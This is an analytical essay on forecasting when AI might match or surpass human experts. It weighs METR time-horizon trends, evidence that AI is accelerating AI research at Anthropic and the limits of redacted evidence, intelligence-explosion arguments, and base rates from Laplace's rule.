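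The new tasks account for part of the faster growth. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The revision cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line between them steeper.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
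| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR and less than two months earlier had predicted slower progress. Going from one hour to 12 in just under a year means doubling about every three months. But the doubling time was nearly five months if the true value for Opus 4.6 was at the bottom of its interval, and less than two months if it was at the top.

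The interval is so wide because METR has few long tasks. Of its 228 tasks, only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's (2026) analysis of its own assumptions shows how sensitive its estimates for the strongest models are. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very short tasks. If it had passed every task under 15 minutes, its performance would have been better, but its 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to nine because the fitted curve would have been steeper. Leaving out the tasks published online would instead have cut the horizon to about seven hours, although Anthropic said it hadn't trained the model on them.

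The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, even though a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same number moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would be wrong if more skilled people did METR's harder tasks, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this with the published data.

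### An extrapolation, worked through

Suppose we want to know when AI could succeed 80% of the time at a task that takes a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. In May 2026, the best model on METR's graph had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person about 3.1 hours. Getting from there to 2,000 hours would take about 9.3 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 2,000 / 3.1). Multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the time needed to reach 2,000 hours.

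| Target for the 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Date at four months each | Date at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | 3.7 | August 2027 | July 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | End of 2029 | September 2032 |

A four-month doubling time is close to the rate since 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives the same estimate in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Tripling the target or starting from a third of the horizon adds only 1.6 doublings. An error of 2.3 times in the starting value moves the date by about five months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one, while the choice between the two rates moves it by more than two years.

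Even the slower rate gives a date in the early 2030s, well within "decades". The arithmetic is easy to check, so most of the doubt comes from assumptions that the calculation leaves out.

### Which horizon would be enough?

Nobody knows what target the calculation should use. Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project use the trend to forecast an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's best guess was that this would require an 80% horizon of three years, but in April 2026, impressed by Opus 4.6, he reduced it to one year. That change alone brings the forecast date forward by more than six months at the faster rate.

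By August the group had serious doubts about the method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes it as unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and even whether any finite horizon does. The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. The gain is the speed-up minus 1, so doubling a programmer's speed is a gain of 1. Kokotajlo assumes that this gain doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

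This method has a clearer target but a less certain starting point. If AI currently makes programmers only 1.2 times as fast, a gain of 0.2, the date becomes 2029. If it makes them four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff estimated in an internal survey, the date is autumn 2027. Lifland and colleagues found it somewhat encouraging that their methods gave similar dates. But the methods rely on much of the same evidence about coding, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

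An automated coder would also be a long way from AI that outdoes people at virtually everything, and a longer horizon may not close the gap. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because people could split them up. By the same logic, a nurse's year is mostly thousands of short tasks. An AI with a 2,000-hour horizon in software might still be unable to do any of those tasks, and a robot nurse might not need a horizon nearly that long.

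### Will the line stay straight?

Small changes in the doubling time add up. If every doubling takes four months, the 2,000-hour target arrives in mid-2029. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the target arrives in mid-2028. If each later one takes 10% longer, it arrives in early 2031. In the shrinking case, the horizon would become infinite in September 2029, because the doubling times (4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on) can never total more than 40 months.

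There is a serious argument that an AI's horizon could be infinite, because people also fail long tasks more often than short ones. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* looks at whether AI's success still falls faster than people's as tasks get longer. Suppose an AI's odds of success at a one-hour task are 8 to 1 and a person's are 4 to 1, and each time the task doubles in length, the AI's odds are divided by 2 and the person's by 1.5. The person overtakes the AI on tasks longer than about five hours. If the AI's odds were divided by only 1.6, that point would move to about 1,700 hours. If they were divided by 1.5, the person would never overtake the AI, so its horizon would be infinite.

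The post suggests that models have roughly reached the human rate of decline. But the trend was noisy and became statistically significant across companies only when Claude Opus 4.5 was added, and the post describes extrapolating the horizon directly as safer.

Progress could also slow down. Some of the recent speed probably comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. A company that raises reinforcement learning from 1% of its training budget to 50% increases it fiftyfold, but can then at most double that share. Further gains have to come from bigger budgets or better methods.

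Past data can't rule out a ceiling. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR doesn't fit curves that level off, because it has seen no slowing and tiny differences in the data would give very different ceilings. For example, if horizons followed a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 hours, their growth rate at three hours would still be 97% of the original. Nobody could detect that slowdown in measurements that are uncertain by a factor of two.

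Calling the trend exponential is also problematic. Hours measure the length of the tasks, so an AI that goes from one hour to two may not have improved by the same amount as one that goes from 1,000 hours to 2,000. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like those on a thermometer.

Statistical work on METR's data supports this. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI, instead of assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time people need. Difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people about two minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to get from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models moved through this range between 2023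 and early 2025, so the growth of their horizons in those years probably makes their improvement look faster than it was. But horizons kept growing just as fast for the next year, after the models had passed 30 minutes.

### Can software stand in for other work?

METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear goal that a program can check. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon is a hundred times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind. If it is improving just as fast, it lags by a little over two years when horizons double every four months, or almost four years when they double every seven.

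METR also times people who know little about the project before they start, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who has worked on a system for years may finish what METR counts as a two-hour task much faster. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their results are substantially worse when a person judges the work as a whole than when a program runs a set of tests on it.

In November 2026, METR extended its tests in response to these problems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on checkable tasks is still exponential. But METR's staff found none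 of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

AI is improving at work that is hard to check. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But two ratings are too few to give a trend that can be extended, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish.

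The sharpest criticism comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares METR's scale with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. Naam's figures imply that, at 80% success, the horizon for real work is only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. For the same models, METR's scale would imply horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

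A constant gap of 33 times would delay every forecast date by about five doublings, or 20 months at the faster rate. Naam makes the more damaging claim that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts. If that continues, METR's trend line will be a poor guide to AI's ability to do real work at any date.

Two things weaken the comparison. METR didn't measure the longer horizons, which were converted from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Some of the jobs employees give an AI may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of the jobs are impossible, an AI has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no AI could reach 80%.

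A 12-minute horizon also seems to contradict OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which said in September that the company had built an "automated research intern" able to do some well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Both can be true if the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. In METR's formula, a β of 0.3 and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes give a 50% horizon of about 20 hours. Such a system would complete nearly half of three-day tasks but fail one in five 12-minute tasks, so a manager would have to check all its work.

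### An earlier extrapolation, from the brain

Before METR's graph, the best-known extrapolation was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked when someone could afford enough computing to train a "transformative" AI, one whose effects would rival those of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how much computing that would take using several comparisons with biology, called biological anchors.

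One anchor is the computing a brain does while a person grows up. If the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 10^24 in its first billion seconds, or 32 years. The highest anchor, all the computing done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, is about 10^41 operations. Other anchors fall between these two. Cotra weighted the anchors, projected how fast computing would get cheaper, training methods would become more efficient and budgets would grow, and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

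The date depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose a developer could afford 10^24 operations in 2020 and that this amount, adjusted for better methods, grows tenfold every two and a half years. Transformative AI would then arrive in 2047 if it needs 10^35 operations, in 2040 if it needs 10^32, and in 2055 if it needs 10^38. With tenfold growth every two years, the 2047 date moves to 2042. The anchors span 17 powers of ten, so the choice of weights greatly affects the date.

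By most estimates, developers passed 10^24 operations in a training run in the early 2020s, and GPT-4 used more than ten times as many. GPT-4 didn't transform the economy, so using as much computation as a human brain does while growing up was not enough with the methods of the time. Cotra had given that anchor little weight. In 2022 Cotra moved the median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, partly because AI that automated AI research might be enough to count as transformative, and partly because training on short tasks seemed to be working better than expected. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasting models based on computing now centre on the 2030s.

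The report's main idea, that enough computing plus roughly today's methods will produce the ability, is still in dispute.

### Are current methods enough?

The case for scaling, which means training larger models with more computing and data, rests on a pattern that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2020. A language model's error at predicting text fell smoothly as the computing used to train it grew, roughly in proportion to the computing raised to the power −0.05. Each doubling of computing cut the error by about 3%, so halving the error would take about a million times as much computing (2^20). The pattern held over many orders of magnitude, and models that predicted text better were also better at translation, programming and many other tasks.

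But the rule predicts only the error, not how low it must be before a model can run a school, or whether a model could learn to do that by predicting text at all. Supporters of scaling reply that since 2020, models have kept gaining abilities that critics thought were out of reach. They can now also cite METR's study of Anthropic, which found progress running at about twice its earlier pace, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

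Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has long argued that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level AI. One of his arguments is that if a model has a small chance *e* of going wrong at each step and can't recover, its chance of getting through *n* steps is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, it would complete 1,000 steps 37% of the time, but 10,000 steps only about once in 22,000 attempts.

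The argument is weakest where it assumes that the model can't recover from its mistakes. If the model notices and fixes 99% of them, it completes the 10,000 steps 90% of the time. Agents that finish day-long programming tasks show that models do recover, at least where they can run a program and see whether it works. GPT-5 also always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others of the same length, which suggests that it failed because it lacked particular skills, not because of random slips.

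LeCun's other argument has held up better. He thinks text contains too little about the physical world, and AI needs an internal model of how things move and what actions cause, which it could learn from video and other sensory data. He left Meta in late 2025 to build such systems. Hardly any of the 2026 results test this argument, because they come from work done on a computer.

Gary Marcus objects that neural networks do badly on cases that differ from their training data. He favours combining them with explicit rules and symbols like those in ordinary programs. In a 2022 essay, he argued that deep learning, the method behind language models, was "hitting a wall". The growth in horizons since then is evidence against a general wall. But Marcus pointed out in 2025 that leading models had begun to write and run programs as part of their reasoning, which is close to the combination he had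 recommended.

METR's November results fit Marcus's criticism fairly well, as does Hong's finding that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees. Models do best on tasks they can practise against an automatic check and worst on tasks where success is hard to define. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks. Supporters of scaling can reply that models are improving at those tasks too, but later than at tasks that can be checked automatically.

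In March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published the best-known survey of expert opinion on this question. Of the 475 respondents, mostly academic researchers, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Random error is only about four percentage points either way. The bigger problems are that people who answered may differ from those who didn't, and that the survey is older than every model in the table above except GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

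The question behind the 76% was about a method and had no date, though people often cite the figure as evidence that AGI is far away. A researcher could expect AGI by 2035 and still answer "very unlikely" if they thought someone would discover the missing ideas by then. The answer also depends on what counts as a current approach. Language models that work through a problem at length before answering were only months old when the survey came out. One person could regard them as a continuation of current approaches and another as a new idea that scaling alone would never have produced.

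METR's line covers several such changes of method, from models that only continued a text to agents that use tools and check their own work. Someone can therefore agree with the 76% and still extend the line, as long as researchers keep finding new methods about as often as they did between 2019 and 2026.

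## What if AI speeds up AI research, and can outsiders check?

Extending METR's trend line assumes that each doubling takes about as long as the last. That assumption becomes doubtful once AI helps with AI research. If a better model lets researchers build the next one in nine months instead of twelve, and that one lets them build its successor in seven, the doubling time measured when people did nearly all the work will overestimate how long later doublings take.

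In the extreme case, AI would rapidly make itself smarter by improving its own algorithms, without new chips or data centres. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) calls this a "software intelligence explosion". Whether this could happen depends on how much each improvement in AI helps with the next.

### When does the loop speed up?

Two things slow the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. They also have to test their ideas by training and running models, which requires computing power that faster thinking doesn't provide.

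Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, combines labor and computing power in a simple formula, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also uses:

pace of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If research labor, including work done by AI, doubles while computing power stays the same, progress becomes about 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55).

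Suppose AI improves in equal steps, the first step takes a year, and each step takes 1.3 times as much work as the one before. Each new model is better at assisting research, which multiplies research labor by *g*. With fixed computing power, each step takes 1.3 / g^0.55 times as long as the previous one. If progress depended only on labor, the ratio would be 1.3 / g.

| Research labor at each step | What sets the pace | Length of the first five steps, in months |
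|---|---|---|
| Doubles | Labor alone | 12, 7.8, 5.1, 3.3, 2.1 |
| Doubles | Labor and fixed computing power | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.4, 7.5 |
| Grows by half | Labor and fixed computing power | 12, 12.5, 13.0, 13.5, 14.0 |

In the first row, the steps get shorter so quickly that, on paper, infinitely many fit into 34 months. In the second row, AI helps just as much, but infinitely many steps would take 107 months. In the third row, progress slows down even though every new model makes researchers more productive. With fixed computing power, growth accelerates only if each step multiplies research labor by more than about 1.6.

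Companies keep buying computing power, and Anthropic's spending on it is growing about fourfold a year (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). In Greenblatt's formula, four times as much computing for research makes progress 1.9 times as fast, even with no extra labor. But Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and three more years of fourfold growth would bring that to $640 billion a quarter. Past progress relied on this kind of growth, which has to slow eventually, so extending the trend could also give a date that is too early.

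### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research and development (R&D) is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made the assessment. METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

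METR also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, where someone can state the goal clearly and grade the result. The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

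| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the third row comes from changing assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Points on the index have no natural size, so "twice as fast" means twice as many points a year on one version of the scale, and 1.1 times as fast would mean almost no change.

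METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Mowshowitz notes that anyone looking only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and otherwise no change of pace. Newer internal models make a lasting change of pace more plausible, and including them raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

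### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

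At present, AI mostly helps people do research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require a much larger gain in research labor. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If each normally contributes half of the progress, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If methods contribute two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Better methods require both labor and experiments. Cotra gives the two equal weight, so labor must be multiplied by the square of the speed-up, which is four to nine for a speed-up of two to three times.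 Since ideas have become harder to find in the meantime, Cotra concludes that labor would have to increase roughly tenfold.

This is close to what Anthropic's staff said in informal emoji polls, where their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly treated the polls as very loose evidence. Lifland and colleagues mention an earlier METR study that measured gains of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought that was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Cotra's ten is also very uncertain, because squaring magnifies small changes in the assumptions.

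Tadepalli disputes the 80% figure. If AI makes researchers faster, they can run more experiments, and Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more computing power. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once this extra computing power is included. In a hypothetical case where research labor doubles and computing for research triples, Greenblatt's formula gives a speed-up of 2.4 times. Labor accounts for about 44% of that on a logarithmic scale, where the two contributions add up.

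A forecast needs to separate better software from extra computing power, because software can keep improving after the money for chips runs out. That is true even if Anthropic bought the extra computing power because of AI, in which case someone could argue that AI still deserves the credit. METR's finding about training doesn't settle the matter, since computing power for experiments is a separate part of the budget.

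### How one estimate changed a forecast

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project moved their forecasts sharply earlier. They calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives a similar number, 2^0.8, or about 1.74. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model.

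The group now expects a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the SAR milestone:

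| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent rise in AI's "research taste" (its judgment about what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the gains in labor that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the gain in research speed per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
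| Full model, restricted to cases that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

When they also required the full model to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, its date moved later. Like the group's earlier methods, these rely on much of the same evidence, here Anthropic's data or METR's reading of it, so if the 1.7 figure is wrong, several of the dates are wrong too. At the low end of METR's range, a total speed-up of 1.3 times with 80% due to AI leaves about 1.2 times. That would have surprised hardly anyone, and it is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to Mowshowitz.

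The group has also moved its dates later. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts was 2028. That November, it was around 2030. The forecasts then moved earlier. The table tracks Kokotajlo's medians for each milestone separately.

| Period | Milestone | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to November 2025 | AI that matches top experts | 2028 | About 2030 |
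| January to April 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| April to August 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| August to November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | 2027 |

In April, Eli Lifland's median forecast for an automated coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. In August, it moved to January 2030. Three months later, Lifland expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027.

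A forecaster who kept the same forecast after seeing evidence that had less than a 4% chance under the model would deserve more criticism than one who changed it, though people sometimes mock such changes. Still, the changes show that the earlier evidence left much uncertain. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070, a range that is lost when people repeat only the median.

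The step from an automated AI researcher to AI that beats experts at virtually everything also needs its own argument. Someone who gives the first a 70% chance of arriving before 2028 and the second a 50% chance must believe that the second usually follows within months. The second milestone's definition also varies. In April the group specified cognitive tasks, but in November it described the milestone both as beating top experts "at virtually all tasks" and as automating all white-collar work. Only the "virtually all tasks" description would cover a nurse's work.

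### Would automated research lead to an explosion?

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people draw from METR's assessment. The first is that AI will soon automate AI research, and Davidson's views on this changed a lot. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Davidson's views on this changed only moderately, and Davidson is less confident of it than the AI Futures Project seems to be.

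Davidson breaks the loop into three links: better AI adds research labor, more labor raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The recent evidence mainly supports the first link. Some economists expect limited computing power to block the second almost at once, so that extra labor hardly helps. Davidson thinks a doubling of the pace rules this out, because labor had grown faster than before and computing power hadn't. But if Tadepalli is right that research got more computing power than before, the evidence is weaker than Davidson thinks.

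A shortage of computing power could also become a problem later. Some of the best ideas in AI show their benefits only in very large models. Forethought's examples include the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Automated researchers with little computing power for experiments might reject such an idea because it fails in every test they can run. Davidson notes that METR saw no foreseeable bottleneck, but Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast.

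Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo debated the question in late November 2026. Their host, Patel (2026), summarizes their views in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. In the transcript, Erdil says this is "10-20% likely to happen over the next three years". That period ends in November 2029, almost a year after the deadline in Patel's summary, so Erdil's chance for the earlier date should be a little lower than the summary suggests.

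Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about whether AI can keep speeding up AI research with a fixed stock of chips. Erdil thinks there is insufficient evidence for a speedup of something like ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to automate AI research fully in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects many of AI's present weaknesses, such as needing so much data to learn, to disappear soon afterwards.

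Two fairly small disagreements could produce a gap of this size. A forecaster who sees a 75% chance that research is fully automated by the deadline, and a 70% chance that an explosion follows if it is, gets a 53% chance of both. One who puts those chances at 45% and 40% gets 18%. Both debaters agreed that the difference between them wasn't huge and that society needs a plan either way.

Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040, which is still well within "decades". Someone can reject an intelligence explosion and accept the broader claim, because ordinary progress would have much more time to produce such AI.

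Other well-placed people hold views in between. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows development. Christiano was speaking as a private citizen.

### Evidence that outsiders can't see

The public can't check how METR reached its main conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast methods are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish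 acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

METR could say where a redaction mattered, which is much better than a silent cut. But before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies if it criticised redactions.

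Anthropic's August risk report shows how much can depend on wording. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The published sentence was accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

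The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. Cotra explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted assessment, concluded from the public figures that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

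Cotra reports that Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The filing supports METR's view of the direction, but it doesn't confirm that AI had already doubled the pace of AI research.

The company had reasons both to exaggerate its progress and to understate it. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like rapid progress. But faster progress also brings demands for regulation and stricter duties under the company's own policy. Outsiders therefore can't correct for bias just by lowering every company figure. Companies also make honest mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

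Evidence that outsiders can't inspect should still change their minds, but by less. Suppose someone gave a 30% chance that Anthropic's pace had at least doubled, and thought METR was 80% likely to report a doubling if it had happened and 20% likely if it hadn't. METR's report of a doubling should raise their estimate to 63%. If the redactions make them think METR could easily have misread the evidence, they might raise the chance of a mistaken report from 20% to 40%, and their estimate should then rise only to 46%. Someone who had seen the data could be far more certain in either direction.

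Details about AI and its risks have come mainly from the companies that build it, as AP (2026) noted in its coverage of the assessment. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* accepts that the world can't see what happens inside these companies. It proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how companies allocate computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations the kind of access that its own risk assessors have. Mowshowitz goes further and backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Either approach could help settle the dispute over the 80%, because Anthropic presumably knows how much computing power its researchers used in 2025 and 2026.

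## Which past events could supply a base rate?

People who can't see inside AI companies can still start from a base rate, as insurers do. To estimate a driver's risk of crashing next year, insurers look at how often similar drivers crashed in past years. Those similar drivers are the reference class.

It is much less clear which past events resemble AI that outsmarts humans at virtually everything, because several classes fit and each gives a different base rate. Building such an AI would achieve an ambitious research goal, as powered flight did. The AI would also be a general-purpose technology, one that changes most of the economy, like electricity. If it made the economy grow many times faster, it would belong with the rise of farming and industry. The claim itself is a prediction of imminent upheaval, a class that includes Simon's failed forecast.

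An event's probability can change depending on how we classify the event. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. People usually treat it as a problem only for those who define probability as a frequency, but Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it also affects those who treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief. A forecaster who says "30%" from intuition still has to decide which similarities to past events matter.

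Insurers have the same problem, but it harms them less. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that estimates of accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for selling insurance. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but they can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can find out which way of grouping them predicts best, but forecasters can't run that test for AI surpassing humans at virtually everything, because it will happen at most once.

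### Laplace's rule

Forecasters can avoid choosing among other technologies by using only the number of years that researchers have tried and failed to build such AI. The method comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applies the method to AGI, defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Suppose every year of research has the same unknown chance *p* of producing AGI. Laplace starts by treating all values of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so each failure makes high values of *p* less credible. Averaging *p* over the values that remain credible gives the chance of success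 next year:

∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1

The result is easier to remember if you imagine two extra trials before the real ones, one a success and the other a failure. After *n* real failures, the record then contains one success in *n* + 2 trials.

The chance of failing again is (n + 1)/(n + 2) next year, (n + 2)/(n + 3) the year after, and so on. The chance of failing in all *m* years is the product of these fractions, which simplifies to (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so the chance of success within *m* years is m/(n + m + 1).

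AI became a research field in 1956, at a workshop at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2026 it will have gone 70 years without producing AGI. For the 24 years from then to the end of 2050, Laplace's rule gives a 24/95 chance of AGI, or about 25%.

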